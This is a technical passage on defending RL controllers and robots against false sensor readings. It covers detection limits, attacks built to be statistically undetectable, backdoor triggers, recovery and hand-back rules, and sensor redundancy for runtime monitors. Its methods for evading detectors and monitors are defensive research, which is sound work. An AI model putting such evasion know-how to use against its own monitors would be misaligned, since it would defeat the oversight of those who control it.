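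The method also assumes that the system is deterministic once the actions of the controller and the environment are fixed. Waga and colleagues removed all other randomness from their tasks. A shove the shield can't observe breaks this assumption, because the same recorded history can then lead to different outcomes. The shield also needs a manageable number of distinct observations and actions, and a robot with 29 joints has far too many unless the owner drastically simplifies them.

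### Slowing down, stopping and calling a person

Some machines can reach a safe state without the policy. A wheeled robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at one metre per second squared stops after v²/2a, or 1.13 metres. At half the speed it needs only 0.28 metres. Slowing down is therefore a useful first response to an uncertain alarm. It makes a later stop much shorter and causes only a short delay if the alarm is false.

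The manoeuvre must not depend on the suspect reading. The wheeled robot can brake without knowing the slope of the floor, at least on gentle slopes. A drone can't simply stop its motors, and hovering in one place requires position readings that an attacker may have falsified. A humanoid has to balance even while it lowers itself to the ground.

Calling a person makes most sense after the machine has reached a safe state. A person who can see the robot can then check whether it is really leaning, without relying on its sensors.

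An attacker can also trigger stops deliberately. If a single suspicious reading stops a warehouse robot for a five-minute inspection, an attacker can keep the robot idle with one false reading every five minutes. An owner who expects this could slow the robot after the first alarm and stop it only if suspicious readings continue.

### Matching the response to the attack

Suppose a G1's sensors suddenly report a forward lean of 0.3 radians, although the robot never leaned more than 0.1 in the clean recordings. If somebody has shoved the robot, the lean is real, and a recovery policy may save it by taking a long step forward. A denoiser trained on normal walking would do harm, because it might replace 0.3 with 0.05, and the original policy would continue walking while the robot fell.

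If the robot is upright and an attacker has falsified the reading, the same two responses have the opposite effects. The denoiser's estimate of 0.05 is close to the truth. The recovery policy receives the false lean of 0.3 and takes an unnecessary long step, which may well make the robot fall.

Let q be the probability that the reading is false. If the wrong response always leads to a fall and the right one never does, repairing the observation fails with probability 1 − q, and the recovery policy fails with probability q. A detector that gives both cases the same score doesn't change q, so its alarm doesn't help the owner choose between the two responses. The owner may have other reasons to favour one. For example, a robot in a crowd is more likely to be shoved than one in a locked room with an exposed wireless network.

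In PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang use one score to detect both of their backdoor triggers, a patch of pixels in the image and an opponent's movements. Removing the patch would let the policy behave normally again. But the opponent's movements are real, and removing them from the observation would hide the opponent from the policy. It would be better to switch temporarily to a second policy without the backdoor, which would also help against the patch.

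| Cause of the alarm | Repairing the observation | Recovery policy | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced state | hides a real danger | helps if the state is recoverable | helps only if the machine is stable at rest |
| False observation | helps as long as the estimate is accurate | acts on the false reading unless it receives a repaired one | helps if the manoeuvre doesn't use the reading |
| False observation that has already moved the robot | shows the policy the true state, which it may be unable to handle | helps if it receives an accurate estimate | depends on where the robot is now |
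| Backdoor trigger | helps if the trigger is a false reading | helps if the second policy has no backdoor | helps if the machine is stable at rest |

The third case will be common, because a false observation soon moves the robot. The two responses then have to work together, with the recovery policy acting on the repaired observation:

aₜ = π_aux(r(o₁, …, oₜ))

This works only if the repair function gives accurate estimates in unusual positions, so it needs training data from such positions, for example from simulated runs in which the recovery policy is in control. The defender still has to know that the reading is false before choosing this combination over the recovery policy alone. Knowing that usually requires a second measurement that the attacker can't alter.

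### How long a state stays recoverable

A state is recoverable for a policy if the policy can bring the system from that state back to safety without breaking the safety rule. A robot can leave the recoverable states quickly, so a good response may fail just because it comes too late.

A simple model of balance shows how quickly. Treat a humanoid as a weight at height h above its foot, moving forward at speed v. To come to rest with a single step, it must place its other foot at a distance of:

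x = v × √(h/g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h = 0.7 metres and v = 1 metre per second, the robot has to step 0.27 metres ahead. If it doesn't step, it tips further and gains speed, and the required distance doubles about every 0.19 seconds. If its longest step is 0.5 metres, it has about 0.17 seconds, or eight control steps at 50 per second, before a single step is no longer enough. Swinging the leg forward takes up part of that time.

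The cumulative-sum test with a threshold of 6 would take seven of those steps on average just to raise the alarm. A real robot may still recover by stepping several times or moving its arms, so these figures indicate only the scale of the problem. The owner of an unfamiliar robot has to find the actual limits in a simulator or through careful tests.

While the detector gathers evidence, the policy acts on false readings and may move the robot towards the edge of the recoverable states, leaving less time to respond. A strong response is therefore best made immediately after an alarm, even if the owner has to base it on a rough estimate of the robot's position.

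### When to hand control back

The simplest shield returns control to the original policy as soon as the alarm stops. If the score hovers around the threshold, control can switch back and forth many times a second. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds. For example, the recovery policy might take over when the score exceeds 3, and the original policy might resume only after the score has stayed below 1.5 for 25 steps.

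A low score isn't enough, because the original policy must also be able to continue from the robot's current position. A robot that has recovered into a deep crouch may be stable, but a walking policy that has never started from a crouch may fall at once. The owner can require the recovery policy to first reach a posture from which the original policy has often started successfully, such as standing upright with both feet on the ground.

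Even then, the policy may receive unfamiliar inputs. For example, the G1's walking policy also reads the latest joint commands, and some of these come from the recovery policy for the first few steps after the walking policy regains control. The owner can test in a simulator whether this matters, or blend the two policies' actions over several steps.

Returning to the real sensor after a repair is harder, because the repair function's estimate may have drifted by the time the attack ends. If the estimate is off by 0.045 radians, the true reading will differ from it by that much and may look like a new attack. The detector would then keep raising the alarm, and the robot would keep following an estimate that gets steadily worse.

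A time limit keeps the accumulated prediction error within what the robot can tolerate. If the robot can tolerate an error of 0.02 radians and each prediction adds about 0.002, the typical error reaches that tolerance after (0.02/0.002)² = 100 steps, or two seconds. Individual runs will often exceed it sooner, so the time limit should be shorter than that. If the readings still disagree with the estimate when time runs out, the robot should use the estimate while it is still reasonably accurate to reach a safe position and stop.

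## Attacks that look statistically normal

As the warehouse example showed, an owner without clean recordings cannot detect a false observation. Even an owner who knows exactly what normal operation looks like cannot detect an attack whose records are statistically the same as clean ones.

### What the best possible test can do

Statisticians treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses about an episode's record, meaning all its observations and actions. The record comes either from P, the distribution of clean records, or from Q, the distribution of records under attack. Let α be the share of clean episodes that a detector flags and β the share of attacked episodes that it misses.

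A defender who knows both P and Q can compute how probable the record is under each and raise an alarm when the ratio Q/P is above a threshold. No other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer attacks.

How well this test can do depends on how far apart P and Q are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which AD³ applied to tables of actions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

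Franzmeyer and colleagues use a result from information theory that limits the error rates of every possible detector:

α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

The left side is the divergence between the detector's alarms on clean and attacked episodes. It can't be larger than the divergence between the records themselves, because a detector can't add a difference that the records don't contain. If the records' divergence is zero, the left side is zero too, which happens only when α + β = 1. A detector that flags 3% of clean episodes then flags 3% of attacked ones and misses the other 97%, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

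### False reports with the right frequencies

An attack can do a lot of harm without changing the distribution of records at all. In a one-step example from Franzmeyer and colleagues, each episode starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3. The controller chooses one of two actions, and the episode ends. Suppose the right action earns 2 in state A and 0.5 in state B, and the wrong action earns nothing. These payoffs reproduce the totals in the original example. Without an attack, the average return is:

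1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1

An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the return to zero. But the controller then receives the report "A" in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, which the owner will soon notice. Now suppose the attacker always misreports A but misreports B only half the time:

| True state | Share of all episodes | Reported as A | Reported as B |
|---|---|---|---|
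| A | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The reports have exactly the same frequencies as before, and so do the actions, since the controller chooses them from the reports. The controller acts correctly only in the third of episodes where the attacker reports B truthfully, so its return falls to 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6. No test on these records can detect the attack, however many episodes they cover.

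The owner would notice immediately if the record also contained the true rewards, because most of them would be zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the controller must judge its success from the same observations that the attacker falsifies, as a robot does when it uses its own camera to check whether it has delivered a parcel. The limit therefore depends on which sensors the attacker can reach.

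### Attacks that are almost normal

Few real attacks match the clean distribution exactly. For those that come close, Pinsker's inequality gives a simple lower limit on the two error rates:

α + β ≥ 1 − √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

At a divergence of 0.02, the error rates add up to at least 0.9. In the one-step example, the attacker reaches this divergence by misreporting B 65% of the time instead of 50%. The controller then receives the report "A" in 43.3% of episodes instead of 33.3%, and its return falls from 0.167 to 0.117. An owner who decides after a single episode could flag every report of A. That would flag 33.3% of clean episodes and miss 56.7% of attacked ones, so the error rates would add up to exactly 0.9.

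More episodes help the defender, because the divergences of independent episodes add up. Over 50 episodes the total is 1, and the floor falls to about 0.29. The best test in this example counts how often the controller receives the report "A", and it doesn't reach the floor. If it raises an alarm at 20 or more "A" reports in 50 episodes, its false-alarm rate is about 20% and its miss rate about 27%. From 100 episodes on, Pinsker's inequality no longer guarantees the attacker anything.

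To stay as hard to detect over 50 episodes as over one, an attacker has to deviate less from the normal frequencies. Misreporting B 52% of the time keeps the total divergence at 0.02 but lowers the return only to 0.160. A detector that accumulates evidence can therefore take away most of what the attacker gained by deviating. It can't prevent the return from falling from 1 to 1/6, because an attacker can cause that drop without deviating, which leaves no evidence to accumulate.

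### Why a real defender does worse

The owner of a black-box controller in an unknown environment knows neither P nor Q, but can estimate P from clean recordings, with some error. Suppose the owner of the one-step system knows the normal frequency of A only from 50 clean episodes. The typical error of that estimate is nearly seven percentage points, while the attack shifts the frequency by ten. If the owner compares 50 new episodes with this estimate, the error rates add up to roughly 0.6, compared with 0.47 for an owner who knows the true frequency.

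The problem gets much worse with more readings. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a standard result for methods that estimate a distribution without assuming a particular shape. With N recordings of d readings, the error shrinks only in proportion to:

N^(−4/(4 + d))

Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as many recordings with one reading, about 180,000 times as many with 17 readings, and 10²⁵ times as many with the 96 readings in one frame of the G1's observation. These figures overstate what a real robot needs, because its joints move together in regular patterns that a neural network can learn. Even so, no owner can record enough to learn the full distribution of a humanoid's movements.

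The attacker has a similar problem, since imitating normal operation requires knowing what it looks like. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies detection when the attacker has learned the system by watching it and controls everything the defender sees. The defender has no model of the dynamics, only a Q-function. If the feedback is genuine, the Q-function's estimate for one step should on average equal the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. A persistent mismatch suggests that the feedback is false.

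Let e be the largest error in the defender's Q-function, and let Φ be the smallest effect, over all states and actions, that the attacker's own modelling errors have on these values. Rani and Franceschetti prove that their detector can guarantee to catch the attack without false alarms, given a long enough record, only if:

Φ > 2(1 + γ)e

With γ = 0.99, the attacker's errors must be about four times as large as the defender's. The learning time the defender needs for security also grows in proportion to the attacker's, so if an attacker has been listening for four weeks instead of one, the defender needs roughly four times as much. The theory covers systems with a finite number of states and a defender who sees the rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to a humanoid. But it suggests that an owner should start recording early and make it difficult for outsiders to watch the robot's data traffic.

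### What detectors and people noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the statistical limit on four simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and running with HalfCheetah and Hopper. The controllers used the five-network detector of Haider and colleagues, followed by a cumulative-sum test tuned to flag 3% of clean episodes. A conventional attack was designed without regard to the detector, a "near-normal" attack kept the divergence small, and a "perfect" attack was designed to make it zero. Each table cell gives the share of episodes flagged, then the average return.

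| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Near-normal attack | Perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as clean episodes, as the theory predicts. It flagged the near-normal attacks on HalfCheetah and Hopper even less often than clean episodes. These attackers had a considerable advantage, though, because they knew the dynamics of each task, and Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the near-normal attacks to this detector's sensitivity. A different kind of detector might have caught the near-normal attacks, but only a measurement the attacker did not control could have exposed a perfect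 one.

People did no better. Ten graduate students watched a video of the normal pendulum or CartPole and then judged whether other short clips showed the same system. They said it was different in 81% of clips with the conventional attack, 34% of clean clips and 32% of clips with the near-normal attack. This is weak evidence because the group was small and the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames. The students also saw only what the controller received, whereas somebody standing next to a real robot would see where it actually was.

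Other attacks have evaded simpler checks. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents (2024)* found that, in attacks on a power system controller, 97.6% of the step-to-step changes in attacked readings were within the normal range. A check on each reading's rate of change would therefore miss most of them, although the paper suggests that a learned detector might succeed by looking at many readings together. In 2025, Sun and colleagues' false images in the game Freeway scored about 1.0 on an autoencoder-based anomaly detector, compared with 3.5 to 9.3 for earlier attacks. In 2026, as described above, the detector STRIP did no better than chance against Riaño and colleagues' retrained backdoor.

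### Keeping the controller secret

The evidence suggests that keeping the policy's weights secret reduces the harm from these attacks in some cases but doesn't prevent it. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attacks made for one training algorithm remained substantially effective against policies trained with others. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large losses of reward both with and without access to the policy.

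After testing their attack in simulation, Fan and colleagues tried it on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The attacker again worked from recordings, without access to the policy. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of the 20 runs without an attack and none of the five with random errors of the same maximum size.

They also measured how much less harm the attacks did when the attacker could not use the policy's gradients. They defined harm as the share of a run in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. One attack averaged 82% with the gradients and 65% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Another fell from 84% to 35%. Even without the gradients, both did far more harm than random errors, at 8%. These attacks altered the robot's processed camera data, so the results apply to an attacker who is already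 inside its software.

Keeping recordings of the controller secret may not help either. In simulation, Fan and colleagues replaced the recordings of the target policy with those of a different policy for the same task. Across 33 test conditions, the attacks did about as much harm as before, with a median ratio of 1.03.

In a simulated traffic junction, an attacker did almost as much damage without knowing the controller's weights as with them. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, studied traffic lights that rely on reports from connected vehicles. Drivers waited 5.2 seconds on average without an attack. An attacker who could only exaggerate the traffic on one road raised this to 16.4 seconds without the weights and 17.0 seconds with them.

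An attacker with the weights and no such restriction raised the average wait to 56.4 seconds. Saleh and colleagues conclude that the limits on what an attacker can report matter more than knowledge of the controller. Their comparison doesn't include an unrestricted attacker without the weights, so keeping the weights secret might still help against attackers with more freedom. For the owner of such a system, though, restricting who can send reports is a better use of effort than hiding the weights.

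### What stealth costs the attacker

A detector that an attacker can evade may still be worth having, because evading it usually means doing less damage. In the one-step example, the undetectable attack leaves the controller a return of 1/6 instead of zero. The table of simulated tasks shows how much the difference in damage can vary. On Hopper, the conventional attack reduced the return by 1,720 points. The perfect attack reduced it by only 279, about a sixth as much, even though it was allowed larger changes to the readings. The near-normal attack did about 70% as much damage as the conventional one on Hopper, and about two thirds as much on HalfCheetah and the pendulum.

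On CartPole, the near-normal attack worked almost as quickly as the conventional one, making the pole fall after about 11 steps instead of about 9. When a system fails this quickly, a detector has very few observations to examine, and the attacker doesn't need to keep up the deception for long. A detector therefore deters attackers most when they have to mislead a system for some time before it fails.

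Sun and colleagues found a similar trade-off with false images. The harder they pushed an image towards misleading the policy, the higher it scored on the anomaly detector. In the power system, the attack also became less effective as its changes got smaller, and its effect fell much faster against one type of controller than another. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel (2021)* found that attacks on a controller's commands, instead of its observations, can also be designed to balance damage against the risk of detection. Its attacks still reduced performance in an inventory problem and a simple linear system, so avoiding detection limits the damage attackers can do but doesn't prevent it.

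A detector also stops attackers who don't know about it or lack the skill to evade it. It caught at least 95.6% of the conventional attacks in the table. To evade it, an attacker needs a good model of the environment and control over enough of the readings to keep them consistent. An owner who expects only standard attack programs can gain a lot from a detector that a well-resourced attacker would defeat.

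### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A published detection rate means little unless the testers also tried to evade the detector. Saleh and colleagues call for testing defences against an attacker who adapts to them, rather than against a fixed attack. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the policy, every defence in use and the true state at each step. This is a sensible worst case, because an owner can't be sure what an attacker will find out. Tests that give the attacker less access are also useful, because they show how much the defence depends on secrecy.

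In such a test, the attacker should aim to cause harm before the defence can prevent it, and should target the detector, the response and the policy together. The testers also need to check that the adaptive attack does at least as much damage as an attack that ignores the defence. In many of the adaptive tests of the detector and denoiser, it did less, so it was too weak to be informative. Preparing the attack before the owner fits the detector, as in the tests of PolicyGuard, is not enough either.

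The owner's threshold must be chosen from clean recordings and stay fixed during the test. The results should include false alarms per clean episode, misses, and the harm done before and after the alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues counted the harm as zero in every episode that the detector flagged, which assumes an immediate and perfect response. Running the real response would give a more useful figure. Testing several levels of stealth would also show how much damage an attacker can do at each detection rate.

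How harmful an attack looks can depend on the measure used. In the driving simulator, Fan and colleagues' strongest attack lowered the average return only from 256.5 to 246.7 but raised safety violations from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode. In a drone task, larger changes to the observations raised violations per step from 0.092 to 0.264. But 94% of episodes then ended early, so total violations eventually fell and the stronger attack looked less harmful. Tests should therefore report the return, the violations per step and the share of episodes that end early.

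The tests should also let attackers choose when to strike. Sun and colleagues reduced an undefended Pong policy's score from 21 to about −21 by targeting only a quarter of the steps, so a detector tested only on continuous attacks may look better than it is. The tests should also include attackers restricted to the readings they could really reach, since that restriction mattered so much at the traffic junction.

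## Redundant and trusted sensors

If an attacker can falsify only some of a machine's sensor readings, the rest remain true, and a defender can check the readings against each other. Control theorists have worked out how many sensors this requires.

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room, and an attacker may have taken over one of them. If they show 20 and 26 degrees, the defender knows that one is wrong but not which. If three thermometers show 20, 20 and 26 degrees and at most one is false, the room must be at 20. If two may be false, the defender still knows that some reading is false, but the room could be at 26 degrees. With three thermometers, the defender can therefore detect two false readings but correct only one. A thermometer that the attacker cannot influence gives the room's temperature however many of the others are false.

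Real thermometers also have small errors. If each is accurate to half a degree, two untampered readings can differ by up to one degree, so only a larger difference shows that one is false. An attacker who changes one reading can keep the difference within that limit, but the average of the two readings will then be wrong by at most one degree. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) proves a general version of this. With enough redundant sensors, an attack too small to detect can shift the estimate by at most a constant times the noise.

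These results assume that the attacker can change a reading by any amount, but only on some sensors, whereas a perturbation budget limits the size of the change. Extra sensors give no protection against an attacker who can reach all of them. If attackers can send messages on the G1's internal network, as Benaharon and colleagues assumed, ten tilt sensors on that network might be little better than one.

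### Sensors that measure different things

Most machines have few identical sensors, but the defender can often calculate one quantity from another. For example, suppose a cart on a straight track has three position sensors and three speed sensors. The defender can calculate the speed from a single position sensor by measuring how quickly the position changes, but can't use a speed sensor to find where on the track the cart started.

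A system is observable from a set of sensors if their readings over time, together with the known commands, determine its complete state. The cart is observable from any one position sensor, but not from the speed sensors alone. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls a system k-sparse observable if it remains observable after any k sensors are removed. The cart is 2-sparse observable but not 3-sparse observable, because removing two sensors always leaves at least one position sensor, while removing three can leave none.

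Without noise, two rules follow for a linear system with at most q corrupted sensors:

- To be sure of detecting the attack, the defender needs q-sparse observability.
- To be sure of correcting it, the defender needs 2q-sparse observability.

The cart's owner can therefore detect false readings from two sensors but correct them from only one. With six thermometers in one room, the owner could detect five false readings and correct two.

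To go undetected, an attack must produce exactly the readings that some other state would produce with no attack. The true state and the apparent one must therefore agree on every sensor the attacker left alone. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, two different states cannot agree on all of them, so the attack can be detected.

To correct the readings, the defender must also rule out every other combination of state and attack that could have produced them. Suppose the cart is standing still and its position sensors show 0, 1 and 1 metres. If the attacker can corrupt two sensors, the cart may be at 0 metres with two false readings or at 1 metre with one. More generally, if the attacker can corrupt up to q sensors, two states can be confused even when their true readings differ on 2q sensors, because each state may involve a different set of q corrupted sensors. *Supervisory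 Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* (2017) finds the same doubling in systems that move between separate states, because the defender doesn't know which of two possible attacks is taking place.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give the exact condition for linear systems. A matrix A turns each state into the next, and a matrix C turns each state into sensor readings. Let z be the difference between two possible starting states. The defender can correct q corrupted sensors after T steps if and only if, for every z other than zero:

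|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

Here "supp" means the set of sensors that ever show the difference, and the left side counts them. A difference in the cart's position alone shows on three sensors. Three is more than 2 × 1 but less than 2 × 2, so the defender can correct one false sensor but not two.

Fawzi and colleagues show that the condition is necessary by constructing an attack. If two states produce different readings on only 2q sensors, those sensors can be divided into two groups of q. When the system is in the first state, the attacker changes the first group's readings to match the second state. The readings would be the same if the system were in the second state and the attacker had changed the second group's readings to match the first.

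The condition implies that the defender cannot correct false readings from half the sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost every choice of A and C allows correction when fewer than half are false. This result may not apply to machines such as the cart, because they have a structure that randomly chosen matrices lack.

Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha (2015), in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*, reach the same condition for continuous-time systems. In one of their examples, three sensors measure one quantity and three measure another, and they conclude that the defender can correct only one false sensor. But in the equations they print, each quantity determines the other over time, so their theorem allows two to be corrected. Evidently, the limit can't be worked out just from what each sensor measures.

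### When the defender can detect but not correct

Tang, Kuijper and colleagues (2017), in *Linear system security*, summarise a system's vulnerability in one number, the security index. It is the smallest number of sensors on which any difference between two states shows. They give the example of a system with seven sensors and an index of five:

| Corrupted sensors | Can the defender always detect the attack? | Can the defender always correct it? |
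|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 or 4 | yes | no |
| 5 or more | no | no |

The middle row shows a second reason to separate detection from response. With three or four corrupted sensors, the alarm is reliable, but even a perfect repair function may fail to determine the true state. The owner then needs a response that doesn't depend on the true state, such as braking.

The defender can also choose an action that is safe in every state the readings allow. If the defender can detect q corrupted sensors, each choice of q sensors to ignore leaves at most one possible state, so only finitely many states are possible. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) derives conditions under which a controller can keep a linear system safe in this situation. If two thermometers show 20 and 26 degrees, the owner needn't do anything when the safety limit is 30, but should cool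 the room when the limit is 25, which does little harm if the room is really at 20.

### A monitor for a mobile network

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies these ideas to a monitor that switches to a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture. It is a single-author preprint with no sign of peer review. Its code is not yet public, so its numerical results in particular need independent confirmation.

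In the preprint's model, a learned policy balances traffic between neighbouring mobile-phone cells. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when a cell approaches overload. The monitor reads counters inside the base stations and figures derived from handset reports. An attacker who owns phones can influence those figures but cannot forge the counters.

Al-Eryani proves that a monitor can keep the network safe without switching unnecessarily if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The theorem assumes no noise or delay, and an attacker who can influence the learned policy and move the network towards overload in a way that shows on only 2q channels. If the attacker hides the change on q of those channels, the monitor can't tell whether the network is in danger or the other q channels are false. Switching safely and only when necessary therefore requires as much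 redundancy as correcting the readings.

The main simulation has six cells in a ring, six handset channels and two base-station counters. The load deviation must stay below 1, and the simulation can tolerate one corrupted channel. Al-Eryani attacked two channels and compared several monitors.

| When the monitor switches | Step of the switch | Highest load deviation |
|---|---|---|
| when the possible state chosen by the attacker looks dangerous | never | 52.9 |
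| when an average-like estimate from all channels looks dangerous | 14 | 0.77 |
| as soon as the possible states disagree | 5 | 0.23 |
| when the worst possible state looks dangerous | 13 | 0.58 |

The monitor in the last row checks every state consistent with the readings. Without noise, the true state is always one of them, so this monitor cannot miss a dangerous state. It also left the learned policy in control eight steps longer than the monitor that reacted to any disagreement. The average-like estimate did nearly as well in this test, but it isn't guaranteed to catch every dangerous state.

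Even this monitor fails if its information is out of date. It reconstructs the state at the start of a short window of readings, then must calculate how the state has changed since. When Al-Eryani left out that calculation, the monitor switched at step 18, two steps after the network had become unsafe.

Noise makes the list of possible states longer. Al-Eryani shows that the monitor remains safe if the list still includes the true state, but a longer list causes more unnecessary switches. An attacker can also force a switch by pushing the network close to danger. These switches leave the owner with a machine that is safe but less useful, like a warehouse robot that stops at every suspicious reading.

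### Asking only what safety requires

A defender often needs to know only whether the system is safe, which can take less redundancy than finding its complete state. Suppose the cart is safe as long as it stays below a speed limit. All six sensors reveal its speed, directly or through changes in position, so the defender can find the speed even if two sensors are corrupted. The defender can find the position as well only if no more than one is corrupted.

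Al-Eryani proves that the same condition applies if the observability requirement covers only the quantities that matter for safety. In the ring of six cells, the number of tolerable corrupted channels rises from one to two if safety depends on only one cell or on two opposite cells, and to three if it depends only on the total load. The number stays at one if the safety rule covers three cells.

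Across 32 simulated networks with different layouts, a rule about total load raised the tolerable number in 78% of cases, and a rule about individual cells raised it in 56%. Neither helped in networks arranged as a chain. Owners therefore have to check their own system, and shouldn't leave out something important just to get a higher number. For a walking robot, a detector that only has to predict falls may be able to ignore false readings of the robot's location, but one that has to prevent collisions can't.

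### Which sensors to protect

The calculations so far assume that the attacker can corrupt any channel. If some channels are out of reach, the system can tolerate many more corrupted ones. Al-Eryani added a third base-station counter to the ring, which raised the total to nine channels. The system could then tolerate two corrupted channels if the attacker could also reach the counters, but all six handset channels if the attacker could reach only those.

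The reason is the same as for the trusted thermometer. The three counters determine the state on their own, so the defender can ignore all the handset reports. Two counters don't determine it, and trusting them left the tolerable number at one. The increase from two to six depends entirely on the assumption that the attacker cannot reach the counters.

The choice of trusted sensors can matter more than their number. One trusted position sensor is enough to determine the cart's complete state, but trusted speed sensors leave its position unknown however many there are. The effect of placement can also be unintuitive. In the ring, the system tolerated two corrupted channels when the counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were on opposite sides. Al-Eryani warns that a different layout could reverse this result.

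Together, the trusted sensors must reveal every independent way the state can change. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general. A simple method found it in all five of Al-Eryani's test networks by repeatedly adding the sensor that revealed the most changes still hidden.

### What authentication cannot show

A digital signature can show that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody altered it on the way. This stops an attacker from forging messages on a network, but it doesn't show that the reading describes the state correctly. If an attacker points a hair dryer at a thermometer, the thermometer correctly measures the hot air and signs the result, which passes every authenticity check although the room is still cool. Camera images of the textured ball that misled robot models would pass too.

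An attacker can also make the dangerous condition real. In the mobile network, someone who owns many phones can use them to overload a cell, and every report of the overload will then be true. This is a displaced-state attack, so a monitor can detect the danger and respond. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the backup controller kept the network safe when the attacker added up to two sessions per period, but not when the attacker added five. The monitor switched correctly in both cases, but the backup controller was too weak to handle the larger load.

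A trusted sensor must be protected from physical interference as well as from forged messages. Comparing several reports doesn't remove this requirement. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their messages agreed. All five accurately reported what they had inferred from falsified readings, so their messages agreed and their scores stayed high while the network became unsafe. The same monitor easily identified an agent whose report differed from the rest.

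### The problem of hidden dynamics

All these theorems assume that the defender knows how the system behaves, but the owner of a black-box controller in an unknown environment does not. The owner could estimate a model from recordings, but even a very accurate model can give the wrong answer. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the simulated ring, with an error of 0.144% in the matrix that describes the dynamics. Calculations with this model showed the system tolerating three corrupted channels, when it could actually tolerate only one.

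Suppose, for example, that a small fitting error in the cart's model makes each speed reading rise by an extra 0.001 metres per second for every metre of position. By a mathematical test, a speed sensor would then reveal the position, and the defender would appear able to correct two false sensors instead of one. In practice, the speed readings would be useless for estimating position, because even if the true speed were known, an error of 0.01 metres per second in a reading would correspond to an error of ten metres in the position.

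Al-Eryani's solution is to measure how strongly the remaining sensors reveal the state, and to count only differences large enough to stand out from the noise. With a suitable minimum size, the fitted model gave the correct answer of one. The owner still has to choose that minimum, which requires knowing how large the noise is and how much error the monitor can tolerate.

Robots add a further difficulty because their dynamics are usually nonlinear. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha, 2020) gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for secure estimation in such systems, so a system that fails it may or may not be vulnerable. *Secure Data Reconstruction* (2025) takes a data-driven approach, but recordings can replace the system's equations only to the extent that they cover the situations an attack creates.

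Hidden dynamics also hinder the attacker. The attack on the ring requires an exact model, because any error makes the hidden change appear on channels the attacker doesn't control. With a 1% error in the attacker's model, the visible change exceeded the assumed noise in 92% of 400 random trials, and with a 0.5% error it did so in 76%. This protection isn't enough on its own, since a patient attacker can improve the model.

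### A separate measurement for the detector

An owner can avoid most of the modelling problem by comparing two sensors that measure the same quantity. The owner of a G1 could attach a second tilt sensor and connect it directly to the detector, without using the robot's internal network. A black-box policy cannot accept an extra input, but the owner is free to give the detector one. Its score could be:

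scoreₜ = |oₜ − uₜ| / σ

Here oₜ is the tilt that the policy receives, uₜ is the tilt from the trusted sensor, and σ is the typical difference between them in clean recordings. This comparison doesn't require equations for the robot's movement, because both sensors should show the same tilt whatever the robot does.

Suppose σ is 0.005 radians and the policy suddenly receives a forward lean reading of 0.30. If the trusted sensor shows 0.29, the score is 2 and the lean is almost certainly real, so a recovery policy should take over. If it shows 0.02, the score is 56 and the policy's reading is false, so the owner can replace it with the trusted one. An attacker cannot make the trusted reading match the false ones, even if the false ones are statistically normal.

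Detecting a false reading again requires less information than correcting it. A cheap sensor that updates ten times a second may be good enough to detect a large false tilt, but the walking policy needs fifty readings a second to keep the robot balanced. The comparison checks only the tilt reading, so an attacker could still falsify the joint positions. An attacker could also change the tilt by less than the detector's threshold.

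If the owner can protect only one sensor, a tilt sensor is a better choice than a rotation sensor. The detector can work out how fast the robot is turning from changes in its tilt. To work out the tilt from a rotation sensor, it would have to add up the sensor's readings from a known starting position, and a constant error of 0.002 radians per second would grow to 0.2 radians in 100 seconds.
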